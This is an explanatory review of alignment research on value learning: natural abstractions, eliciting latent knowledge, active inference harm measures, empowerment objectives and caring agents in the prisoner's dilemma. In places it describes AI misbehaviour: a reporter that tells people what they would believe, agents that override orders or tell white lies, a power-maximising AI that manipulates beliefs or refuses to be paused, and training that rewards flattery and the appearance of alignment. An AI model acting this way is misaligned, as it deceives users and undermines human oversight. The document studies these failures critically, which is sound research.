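Values are a property of a person rather than a separate thing, much as a branching pattern is a property of a tree. Wentworth still expects a learner's concept of a human to separate into parts, with values as one of them. In *Alignment By Default* he gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, will end up with a simple embedding of human values. Most of his doubt is about how properties of natural abstractions work, and whether natural abstraction is the right idea at all. He gives only about a 10%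 chance that such an embedding will form and ordinary training will then produce an aligned AI.

Wentworth later said that the 70% had been for the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85%. This narrows the claim, since the original essay says "human values". He was less sure that values themselves are a natural abstraction, partly because they differ so much between cultures. On this view, the kitchen assistant's model probably has ready-made concepts of coffee, a broken machine and an annoyed colleague. It may have no ready-made concept of how much annoyance this person thinks a good coffee is worth, and the assistant would have to learn that separately.

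Even a simple embedding could be hard to find. Wentworth warns that researchers might not recognise it, because they do not know what kind of mathematical object they are looking for.

Everyday concepts also have blurred edges. When asked on AXRP whether a whale is a fish, Wentworth replied that whales lie on the edge of the fish cluster and also belong with mammals, and that the better grouping depends on whether one is studying body shape or genes. Blurred edges are fine in conversation, but a system that optimises for a concept tends to end up at them. For example, an assistant told to supply "coffee" as cheaply as possible would soon switch to chicory, a coffee substitute.

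### A condition that guarantees translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be certain that its concept is translatable into another's terms. Two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must fully account for the connection between the two parts. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*:

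$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either part alone is enough to work it out:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

Here H is the remaining uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), and ε is zero in the exact case. Temperature is a standard example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature of the whole, and once the temperature is known, distant chunks provide no further information about each other. The concept of a dog can work similarly, according to an earlier post also called *Natural Latents*. Two large random samples of dogs show roughly the same general properties of dogs, and the samples are independent given those properties.

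The theorem is that a natural latent variable is a function of any latent variable the other agent might use, as long as the other agent's variable satisfies mediation. Mediation means that all the information shared by X₁ and X₂ passes through the other agent's variable. Anyone can work out Λ from either part, so Λ is shared information and can also be worked out from that variable. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The other agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, so a concept that is certain to be translatable must be recoverable from each. If both agents' variables are natural, each determines the other.

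Suppose the office buys either dark or light beans each week, with equal probability. The person thinks of the dark beans as "the good beans", while the assistant may classify the beans by supplier and delivery code. X₁ is what people say about Monday's cups, X₂ is what they say about Tuesday's, and each drinker identifies the roast correctly 90% of the time. Given the roast, the remarks on the two days are independent, so mediation holds exactly.

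With one cup a day, the remaining uncertainty about the roast is 0.47 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's bound on the uncertainty left after translation is twice that, or 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless because there was only one bit to begin with. With nine cups a day, the remaining uncertainty falls to about 0.005 bits and the bound to about 0.01. Any codes the assistant uses to explain the remarks must then almost completely determine whether these are the good beans. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way. They expect it to give much better bounds for repeated rolls of a biased die, but do not calculate them.

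### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem guarantees that some function exists from the machine's variables to the person's concept, but someone still has to find it, and it could be extremely complicated. As Wentworth notes on AXRP, a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out. The theorem therefore does not establish the simple embedding that *Alignment By Default* predicts. Wentworth supports that prediction with the plausible but unproved idea that training favours solutions that still work when the system's parameters or the data change slightly.

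Many of the wishes behind the pointers problem also fail the conditions. Redundancy suits public, repeated things such as roasts and dogs, but it excludes anything that shows up in only one place, however much people care about it. The missing person's happiness cannot be worked out from two separate places, and "Ruth is pleased" leaves no trace at all. Wentworth acknowledges that the current framework does not cover mathematical concepts, though he expects it to extend to them. A fair deal may depend partly on such abstract ideas.

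Natural latent variables also do not always exist. Two parts of the world have an exact natural latent variable only if some quantity can be determined from either part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. In most cases of interest, these conditions hold only approximately.

The agents also have to agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, though not about everything else. Near agreement is not enough, as Wentworth and Lorell showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Their counterexample is a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The whole message is very nearly a natural latent variable for the first agent, while the second agent's natural latent variable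 is empty because it expects the input and output to have nothing in common. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits by the usual measure, but their natural latent variables differ by about a million bits.

Wentworth and Lorell partly repaired this by constructing the latent variables in a particular way, which makes the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. They also proved a general bound for this construction, but it gets worse as the number of variables grows. A commenter questioned whether the counterexample needed repairing, since a single short paper can rightly change how scientists divide up their subject. Another doubted that people and AI systems trained on similar data would differ in this way. Both points seem fair, but accepting them means relying on an expectation instead of a guarantee. The problem is also most likely to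 arise where an AI has learned something important that people have not, which is where a reliable translation would be most useful.

The evidence that different learners form the same concepts is mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, review studies in which image networks with different designs developed similar internal circuits. In other studies, networks learned features that their counterparts lacked, and networks with the same architecture and order of training data still learned different representations of a mathematical task. Chan and colleagues also point out that learners might use the same information but combine it differently. One might track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. For people to understand a machine's concepts, the natural concepts must also be fairly distinct, and general learners must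 be able to acquire all of them.

They report that one of Wentworth's hoped-for proofs, which would have connected natural abstractions to a convenient family of probability distributions, turned out to be wrong. He told them there was an 80% chance that the claim it was meant to prove was also false. They also cite another alignment researcher, Charlie Steiner, who worries that there may be too many similar natural abstractions for the idea to be useful. The 2025 theorem came later and does not depend on the failed proof. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers. It also lists newer theories of concepts, such as Sam Eisenstat's "condensation".

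### Asking the machine what it knows

If the machine's model contains the answer to a question, people might be able to get it by asking. Hibbard's design depends on this, because its designers question the learned model in ordinary language. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, explains why the answers may be unreliable.

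ARC's main example is an AI that guards a diamond and has learned to predict what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal state could register the theft even though the footage looks normal. To detect such a theft, designers train a *reporter*, an added component that reads the internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people believe they know the answer.

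Two kinds of reporter could pass this training. A *direct translator* answers according to what the AI's model represents. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after watching the footage. They disagree only when the person would be wrong, which is when people need the reporter.

In the kitchen example, people might look at 1,000 photographs of the fridge and record whether it contains fresh milk. If they are always right, both reporters get a perfect score. If they mistake sour milk for fresh in ten of the photographs, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels but the direct translator matches only 990, so training favours the wrong reporter. Discarding the doubtful photographs would only make the two scores equal again.

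ARC considered ways to favor the direct translator, including a preference for simpler reporters, and looked for a case in which each would fail. A preference for simplicity fails if the machine's concepts are very unlike human ones. Translating them is then complicated, and it may be simpler to report what people would believe, since the machine may already have a good model of that for predicting them. If Wentworth is right about natural abstractions, the direct translator should be much simpler, and a preference for simplicity might be enough. Both lines of research therefore depend on how similar the machine's concepts are to human ones, which is an empirical question. Wentworth told the AXRP podcast that he and Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, had come to essentially the same problem from very different directions.

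No general solution appears to exist as of 2026. ARC later turned to mathematical explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. With such an explanation, designers might notice when the network predicts a normal picture of the diamond for an abnormal reason. This would warn them about the thief even if they could not translate the reason into words.

It would not help with Ruth's coffee pot, because ARC's problem concerns questions that have a definite answer in the machine's model, and whether Ruth is pleased is not one of them. A direct translator could report at most that the question assumes something the model does not contain, and the person would still have to decide what to do with the pot.

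## Turning another's preferences into the agent's goal

An assistant could understand exactly what the coffee drinker means by "a decent coffee" and still have no reason to make one. Its designers have to give it a goal that depends on what it knows about the person. This is hard to do in a trained neural network, but an active inference agent keeps its preferences in its world model, where designers can write them in directly. They still have to decide whether the agent should pursue preventing harm to the person, maximising the utility function it has inferred, widening the person's choices, or some other goal.

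### How an active inference agent scores a plan

An active inference agent gives each plan a score, called its *expected free energy* and written G, and favours plans with low scores. Da Costa and colleagues split the score into two parts:

$$G = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P(\eta \mid a, d)\,\|\,P(\eta \mid d)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(\eta \mid a, d)}[-\log P(o \mid \eta, d)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

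Here a is the plan, d is the data so far, o is the future observations and η is the state of the world outside the agent. *Risk* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts from the plan and the outcomes it prefers. *Ambiguity* is how unpredictable the agent's observations would be even if it knew the state of the world.

Active inference has no separate reward. The logarithm of an outcome's preferred probability can serve as its utility, and a low expected free energy (G) then guarantees a high total of expected utility and expected information gain. Da Costa and colleagues argue that an active inference agent will be cautious, avoiding outcomes with low probability under its preferences and asking questions before it acts in an unfamiliar situation.

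The risk term supports this argument more than the ambiguity term does. Suppose the assistant serves a drink and the person comments on it. If they tell the truth 95% of the time, the ambiguity is 0.199 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). If they praise half of all drinks whatever they think, it is 0.693 nats, so the assistant has a reason to seek out honest comments. But the ambiguity term does not penalise a lack of observations. A switched-off microphone has zero ambiguity because its output is perfectly predictable. The assistant's reason to ask must therefore come mainly from risk, since a plan that includes a question can lead to better predicted outcomes.

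### Asimov's First Law as a formula

Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as the log evidence for that person's own world model:

$$\text{well-being} = \log P(d) = -\text{harm}$$

In this formula, d is what the person experiences and P is the probability their model gives it. If their model gives coffee a probability of 0.9 and tea 0.1, the harm to them is 0.105 nats from coffee and 2.30 nats from tea. Other active inference researchers already use this definition of harm. Da Costa and colleagues say that simulations based on it have reproduced known behaviour of groups of organisms under harm, and they count this as some support after the fact.

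On this view, an AI is aligned with a person if it behaves as the person's model says things should. Da Costa and colleagues concede that a rock lying still can meet this standard without being any help. They therefore turn to the first of Asimov's laws, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. Their version keeps the formula for G but removes every preference except one about the person's harm, written h here:

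$$G = D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P(h \mid a, d)\,\|\,P(h \mid d)] + \mathbb{E}_{P(h \mid a, d)}[-\log P(o \mid h, d)]$$

The assistant still has to model the machine, the notice and the person's beliefs to predict harm, but it has no preferences about them. The designers choose the preferred distribution P(h | d) so that low harm is more probable than high harm, for example by making the probability fall exponentially as harm rises.

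Da Costa and colleagues don't put numbers into the formula, so the figures that follow are invented. Suppose there are only two outcomes, low harm and high harm, and the designers give them preferred probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After seeing one cup of tea, the assistant is 65% sure that the person prefers tea. If it brings tea on the strength of this guess, the risk is

$$0.65 \ln\frac{0.65}{0.9} + 0.35 \ln\frac{0.35}{0.1} \approx 0.227 \text{ nats}$$

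If the assistant asks first and the person's answer is right 95% of the time, the risk falls to 0.017. So far, the formula leads to sensible choices. The table adds two more plans and a second set of preferences, and leaves out ambiguity.

| Plan | Chance of low harm | Risk if preferred probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 | Risk if they are 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the guess | 65% | 0.227 | 0.971 |
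| Accept a 10% chance of high harm | 90% | 0 | 0.144 |
| Ask first | 95% | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| Rule out high harm | 100% | 0.105 | 0.010 |

With the first set of preferences, the perfectly safe plan scores worse than the plan with a 10% chance of high harm. An assistant that knew the person's taste for certain could improve its score by deliberately bringing the wrong drink one morning in ten.

This happens because the agent is trying to match a distribution, not to get as much of a good thing as it can. If q is the predicted probability of each outcome and p the preferred one, the risk is

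$$\sum q \ln q - \sum q \ln p$$

The first sum is a bonus for unpredictability, and the second, with its minus sign, is the expected penalty for the outcomes. The safe plan has a penalty of 0.105 and no bonus. The plan with a 10% chance of high harm has a larger penalty, 0.325, but its bonus is also 0.325, so the two cancel out.

A sharper preferred distribution makes the defect smaller. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the four plans are ranked correctly, but a plan with a 2% chance of high harm would score 0.004 and still rank ahead of the safe plan, which scores 0.010. The designers can't remove the defect by setting the preferred probability of high harm to zero, because every plan with any chance of high harm would then have infinite risk, and the assistant could no longer distinguish asking from guessing. The exponential distribution has the same problem, since the plan with the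 lowest risk would reproduce the whole curve, including its rare cases of severe harm.

Under the formula, the agent also plans only as far ahead as the person does. Someone who never thinks beyond the afternoon may ask for a fourth coffee at five o'clock and then lie awake that night. Da Costa and colleagues recognise that an assistant should perhaps protect people from harm they don't foresee but will mind later. They expect the problem to shrink when an agent serves several people, because it would then plan as far ahead as the most far-sighted of them.

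### Learning the other two laws

Asimov's Second Law requires a robot to obey people unless this would break the First Law, and his Third Law requires it to protect itself unless this would break either of the first two. Da Costa and colleagues leave the agent to learn these two laws instead of writing them in. They put the other variables back into the formula with flat preferences, so the agent doesn't care about them at first, and let it learn which preferences help it to prevent harm. A robot would learn that disobedience harms people and that it can't prevent harm if it no longer exists.

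The lesson about obedience is weaker than it looks, because this theory counts disobedience as harmful only insofar as it surprises the person. Each refusal makes the next less surprising, and so less harmful. If the person gives their assistant a 95% chance of obeying, a refusal does them 3.0 nats of harm. After weeks of refusals, they may expect obedience only half the time, and the next refusal does them 0.69 nats of harm. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would override orders it thought were bad for the person, and that it might tell white lies.

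They say that nobody is close to building these laws into anything beyond toy examples. If so, the defect in the risk term might be a detail to fix later, but the definition of harm needs attention now because the rest of the design relies on it.

### Expecting something is not wanting it

Suppose the person gets a migraine after nine out of ten long meetings and has learned to expect one. Under the definition, a migraine counts as 0.105 nats of harm and a clear head as 2.30 nats, so an assistant that followed the definition exactly would withhold the painkillers. It would also leave the coffee machine broken if the person had given up hope of a repair.

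Supporters of active inference would reply that the relevant model describes how things should go from the person's point of view, so it gives good health a high probability. Critics of the theory have argued for years about whether one model can do this and also make accurate forecasts, though mostly about human minds rather than AI. In what is called the *dark-room problem*, they ask why people don't shut themselves in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens, if minds only try to avoid surprise.

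*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, sees a dilemma, because surprise depends on the model an agent uses to interpret its senses. If an agent can have any model at all, the claim that it avoids surprise is true by definition. If it has no model and only registers raw sensations, it should head for the nearest dark room.

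Friston replies that the argument confuses two quantities. H(s) measures how variable the sensations s are, and it is low in a dark room. H(s | m) is the average surprise of those sensations for an agent with model m. People's models predict a varied life, so a dark room surprises them. Some animals have evolved to live in caves, and they do stay in the dark. The philosopher Clark agrees with much of this but worries that a theory compatible with so many ways of life may explain little about any one of them.

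In 2020, the psychologists Sun and Firestone reopened the argument in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argue that hunger doesn't solve the problem, because a person lying in the dark could predict that they would get hungrier. Saying that people leave because they predict that they don't stay in dark rooms does solve the problem, but the same kind of explanation would account for any behaviour. They compare it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. They also ask why a thirsty person who predicts that they are drinking water should look for some, when changing the prediction would also remove the error.

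In *Curious Inferences*, one of two replies that appeared the same year, Seth, Millidge and colleagues point out that agents which minimise *expected* free energy over a long period will explore, because what they learn reduces later surprise. They accept that this may not explain in detail why people ride rollercoasters or read poetry. Their reply is also little help to an assistant that uses Da Costa and colleagues' definition, because it counts only the person's surprise at a given time and ignores what the person learns.

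Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions are optimistic and that people act to make these come true. A prediction's *precision*, the confidence the mind places in it, determines whether it works as a goal or as a belief. Precision depends partly on whether the person thinks they can bring the outcome about. A hunger striker has temporarily given a political expectation more precision than the expectation of being fed. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths and then does badly may revise the prediction, which turns a goal into an ordinary belief.

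Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer that nobody can say which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the person desires, so appealing to optimistic predictions reintroduces desires under another name. They imagine a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that meet every bodily need, and doubt that anyone would stay. They also describe someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight and tries to make that prediction false by taking less cash and asking friends to keep an eye on them.

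This last example is the most damaging for the definition of harm. Whether or not desires are a special kind of prediction, people also make predictions that they hope are wrong, and the assistant has to tell these apart from desires. Confidence alone isn't enough to do this, since people can be very confident that they will be ill. The assistant could look at which predictions people work to fulfil. If someone expects the coffee machine to be broken and brings a flask of coffee from home, the flask shows that they don't want it to be broken. But this inference is inverse planning again, and it needs the same assumptions about how people choose. So learning a person's world model isn't enough by itself to show the assistant what they want.

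Another problem would remain even if the designers could pick out the wishes. Suppose the person learns to tell 20 blends of coffee apart and likes them all equally. Each blend now has a preferred probability of 0.9/20, or 0.045, so each does them 3.10 nats of harm, while tea still does them 2.30. The assistant would start bringing them tea, even though only their ability to tell coffees apart has changed. Da Costa and colleagues say that an estimate of well-being will depend on how coarsely the agent's model describes the person. They would choose the level of detail by model evidence, but the model that best predicts a coffee expert may well include the blends.

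### Pursuing the inferred utility function

A utility function avoids both difficulties. It can give a migraine a low value no matter how often migraines occur, and give every blend the same value no matter how many there are. An agent that is unsure of its utility function can average over the candidates, as Dewey's value learner does. An agent that valued low harm at 1 and high harm at 0 would rank the four plans in the table by their chance of low harm, and would never add harm on purpose.

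The weakness of this approach is that the agent pursues whatever is in its utility function, including mistakes. If an assistant took ten days of tea drinking as proof that a person prefers tea, it would confidently supply tea even if that was wrong. If it had learned only about drinks, it might run the grinder during the person's phone calls, because its utility function didn't include noise. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds that people may act against their stated goals, may not know what their goals are, and may change them, and that an agent optimising a slightly wrong version of those goals can do serious damage.

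### Widening the person's choices

Another approach is to give the person more control rather than work toward their specific goals. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens to it later. It is usually defined as the largest possible *mutual information* between the agent's actions and its future states. Mutual information here means how much an observer could learn about those states from knowing the actions.

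In the kitchen, the person can go to the coffee machine or to the kettle. If the machine works, their choice determines which of two drinks they get, which gives them one bit of empowerment. If it is broken and they get tea either way, they have zero bits. An assistant that maximises their empowerment will therefore call the repair firm even if it doesn't know whether they prefer tea or coffee, or whether they have read the notice.

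Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed this as a way to help people whose goals are unclear. They used a simpler stand-in for empowerment, based on how widely a person's possible futures spread out, and tested it with people who were steering a simulated vehicle or device by remote control. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses *effective empowerment*, which takes the person's actual habits of choice instead of the most informative ones possible:

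$$I(a; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

Here s is the current state, a is the person's action and s⁺ is a state they reach later. To estimate this, the method trains two predictors of s⁺, one that takes a as an input and one that doesn't. The assistant earns reward when the first predicts s⁺ better than the second.

The usual definition of empowerment counts options that nobody wants, so a machine that adds an unwanted third drink raises the person's empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58. Effective empowerment ignores options that the person never takes, but it also undervalues firm preferences. A coffee lover who picks coffee 88% of the time has 0.53 bits when the machine works. One who always goes to the machine has 0 bits, because a fully predictable choice carries no information. The assistant would therefore gain nothing by repairing the machine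 for the person who wants coffee most.

The 2024 paper also proves a link between effective empowerment, written 𝓔, and the reward J that the person obtains:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

More empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on reward. The proof assumes noisy rationality with a positive β, a long enough horizon, and a world in which every state is reachable. It also averages J over every goal the person might have, treating all states as equally likely goals, so coffee on the floor counts as much as coffee in the cup. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee anything for a person with one particular goal.

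In tests, an assistant moved obstacles out of a simulated person's way in a small grid. It did about as well as AvE with two obstacles and much better with more. In *Overcooked*, a cooking game, it worked with a program that imitated human players. The table compares its average scores with those of other methods, including one that infers the player's rewards.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random actions |
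|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment scored highest in every layout, but no real people took part, and the comparison with reward inference is weak. Reward inference scored about the same as random actions in two of the layouts and far worse in the third, so it can't have inferred much. In one game, the empowerment assistant waited for the player to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, following the player's lead instead of filling another pot that was nearly full.

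Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tested the idea on people, with a language model that suggests code to programmers. Such assistants often write too much, and the user has to find and fix the part based on a wrong guess. Ellis and colleagues take programs that people have already written, choose a point in the text, and use a language model to estimate how predictable the next words are. Then they train the assistant to write the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to fill in routine code and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

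In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the accepted characters. When a second language model played the programmer, the assistant's success rate on hard problems was an average of 192% higher than that of an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. These results are encouraging, but the study was small and covered only one task. They support a rule about when to stop more directly than they support empowerment, because the training never measures which futures the programmer can reach. The rule also treats predictable code as code the programmer is willing to let the assistant write, so if programmers predictably make a certain mistake, the assistant will learn to make it for them.

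People sometimes want fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might try to stop them. The coffee drinker who wants to quit caffeine and asks the assistant to lock the beans away would have the same problem. Changing one sign in the method would produce an assistant that takes away a person's choices, and the paper warns that such an assistant could be used as a weapon against political opponents.

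*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) applies a related goal to many people at once. It defines a person's power as their ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and would have an AI increase the total across people, with adjustments for fairness. In a gridworld and a set of simple cases, this goal gave the AI many desirable incentives. It could also lead the AI to manipulate people's beliefs, or sometimes to refuse to be paused. According to the paper, these effects may not be bad, since they occur only when they increase human power overall. But this is true only if the AI measures human power correctly, and people are most likely to want to pause the AI when it measures power incorrectly. A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), lists the same side effects and leaves out people's ability to affect one another's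 power.

An assistant that serves one person in a shared office can easily reduce somebody else's. Suppose it reserves the last of the coffee beans for its user. A colleague who could choose between two drinks now gets tea whichever way they turn, and falls from one bit of empowerment to none. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this *bystander disempowerment*. They measure it as

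$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

where J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later moments counting for less. The reference might be an assistant that acts at random.

Yang and colleagues prove that a bystander ends up worse off if the assistant helps its user at the bystander's expense often enough. For example, if the assistant takes five more such actions than the reference assistant would, and the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits from each, the bystander loses at least 1 bit in total and is worse off overall unless the assistant's other actions make up for it. The theorem does little more than add up these losses and gains, and the experiments are more informative. In randomly generated gridworlds where the assistant could move boxes that block people's paths, disempowerment occurred in 27% to 96% of the worlds,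 depending on the conditions.

Yang and colleagues designed these worlds to make the problem occur, so the percentages don't show how often it would happen in a real office. Their simulated bystanders also never adapt, whereas a colleague who kept finding the jar empty would complain or hide some beans. But the rate varied greatly with the assistant's goal even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm.

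## Getting a system to care about what it understands

A con artist selling a forged painting has to know what the buyer admires, what she believes about the painter and what would make her suspicious. He may understand her better than her friends do, but he gives her loss no weight when he plans. Albarracin and colleagues note that psychologists treat perspective-taking and concern as separate abilities, and that some call good perspective-taking combined with weak concern "dark" empathy.

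Like the con artist, an assistant could correctly infer the coffee drinker's preferences and use them only as facts, such as the price of beans, in pursuit of some other goal. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge this in their design, which relies on a separate preference against harm.

### Putting a number on concern

In a study published in February 2026 and revised in August, Albarracin and colleagues separated prediction from concern in simulations of a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other agent does, an agent earns more in a single round by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

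Each agent scores an action by

$$G_{\text{social}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

Here λ is the *other-regarding weight*, which runs from 0 for an agent that considers only itself to 1 for an agent that considers only its partner. Lower scores are better, as with expected free energy, but in these simulations G_self and G_other are just the negatives of the agent's and the partner's expected payoffs.

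Let p be the chance that the partner cooperates. By cooperating, an agent gives up 2 points if the partner cooperates (3 instead of 5) and 1 point if the partner defects (0 instead of 1), so the average cost is 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. The partner gains 3 points if it cooperates (3 instead of 0) and 4 if it defects (5 instead of 1), which averages 4 − p. The weighted advantage of cooperating is therefore

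$$\lambda(4-p) - (1-\lambda)(p+1) = 5\lambda - p - 1$$

The agent breaks even when λ is (p + 1)/5. That is 0.2 if it is sure the partner will defect and 0.4 if it is sure the partner will cooperate, so it has to care more about a cooperative partner before it will cooperate. Under the agents' noisy-choice rule, with β at 4, a value used in the study, an agent with a λ of 0.3 would cooperate 88% of the time with a partner it expected to defect and 12% of the time with one it expected to cooperate. Most people would do the reverse. The agent favors defectors because the formula has no term for fairness, and cooperating with a defector helps the partner more and sacrifices less of the agent's own payoff.

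In the main simulations, pairs of agents played 100 rounds, and the results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds. Some agents learned about their partners as they played. These agents kept many guesses about the partner's habits, including the partner's λ, and gave the most weight to the guesses that had best predicted the partner's moves. They also got a bonus for actions that should reveal how much the partner cares. The table shows how often both agents cooperated when they had the same λ.

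| λ of both agents | With learning about the partner | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

With learning, mutual cooperation passed 50% at a λ of about 0.40 and 80% by 0.50. Pairs with a λ of 0.7 settled into cooperation within about ten rounds and soon returned to it after an accidental defection. In pairs with little concern for each other, a defection usually led to lasting mutual defection.

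These thresholds depend heavily on what the agents expect. For an agent at 0.2 and a partner at 0.7, Albarracin and colleagues report mutual cooperation in 49% of rounds in one experiment and about 2% in another, and do not explain the difference. The two experiments probably used different predictions, since the formula gives 50% if the agent expects its partner to defect and 2% if it expects the partner to cooperate.

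### What better prediction adds

Albarracin and colleagues also compared three kinds of agent, with 25 runs for each pairing. The first was selfish and made simple predictions, the second was selfish but learned about its partner, and the third also learned about its partner but had a λ of 0.6.

| Pair | Both cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents with simple predictions | 0% | 100% |
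| Two selfish agents that learn about each other | 0% | 96% |
| Two caring agents that learn about each other | 95% | 0% |

The ability to learn about a partner helped agents that were already close to cooperating, but it did not make selfish agents cooperate. With a partner at 0.7, learning raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8% for an agent at 0.4, but only from 1.8% to 2.2% for an agent at 0.2.

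The failure of the selfish agents follows from the formula. When λ is 0, the advantage of cooperating is −(p + 1), which is negative for every p, so an agent that considers only the current round has no reason to cooperate, whatever it predicts. The simulations are more a check of the arithmetic than evidence about minds. Albarracin and colleagues say that any design that keeps prediction separate from concern should give the same result, whether or not it uses active inference.

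An agent that looks further ahead may have a selfish reason to cooperate. Agents with a λ of 0.3 played against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. They cooperated 47% of the time when they considered one round and 95% when they considered two, and their average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. But when the partner was another agent with the same λ, which did not reward cooperation this way, planning three rounds ahead reduced mutual cooperation from 19.5% to 14.1%. An assistant that helped people only because it expected something in return might therefore behave well for years and stop once they had nothing left to offer.

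An agent that cares unconditionally can be exploited. When an agent with a λ of 0.6 met one with a λ of 0, the caring agent kept cooperating, the selfish one kept defecting, and the caring agent fell 5 points further behind each round. Better prediction did not prevent this. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, a caring agent forecast the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated, earning nothing. Cooperating was correct by the agent's own standard, because each time it gave up 1 point so that its partner could gain 4, which at these weights is a net gain of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.

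Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ fall when a partner doesn't return the concern, but they did not test this. The idea suits a game between equals better than an office assistant, because people don't want an assistant that cares less about those who are rude to it. An assistant that puts all its weight on its user could still need protection from outsiders, such as a supplier who pleads hardship to sell stale beans at twice the price.

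The study also leaves out most of the work in the proposal's earlier steps. The designers set λ by hand and gave each agent the table of payoffs, so no agent had to work out what its partner wanted. A trained neural network usually has no λ for designers to set. Its motives form during training, and designers have to influence them indirectly.

### The hope that training finds the right target

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* describes how ordinary training might produce the right motives, even though feedback is only a stand-in for what people want. Suppose people rate the assistant's drinks, and one time in 50 a bad drink gets a good rating because the assistant served it with a compliment. With enough accurate ratings, a system trained to get good ratings will learn to compliment people.

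If the ratings are very noisy, however, they may fit "the person likes the drink" about as well as "the person rates the drink highly". If the system already contains the simple model of human values that Wentworth hopes for, further training could lead it to use that model as a stand-in for people's ratings, because this is an easy way to score well.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how long this might last. Suppose that describing the rating process takes 20 bits more than using the ready-made model, and that people press the wrong button 10% of the time. Each disagreement between the two explanations then gives, on average, 2.5 bits of evidence for the rating process. After about eight disagreements, or 400 ratings, the rating process becomes the better explanation. If people press the wrong button 30% of the time, this takes about 2,000 ratings. But noise also makes it harder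 to learn what people like, and the system would learn nothing from completely random ratings. The data therefore have to be accurate enough for the system to pick out the model of human values, but too noisy for it to learn how people produce their ratings. Wentworth says there may be no noise level that meets both conditions.

If a simple internal model of values forms, Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that training will then produce an aligned system. He expects most training objectives to fail because they differ so much from human values that even a little data exposes the difference. He hopes developers will try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want. The main danger is that they will keep systems that are good at seeming to do so. This can happen without a system intending to deceive anyone, and nothing in the process would detect it.

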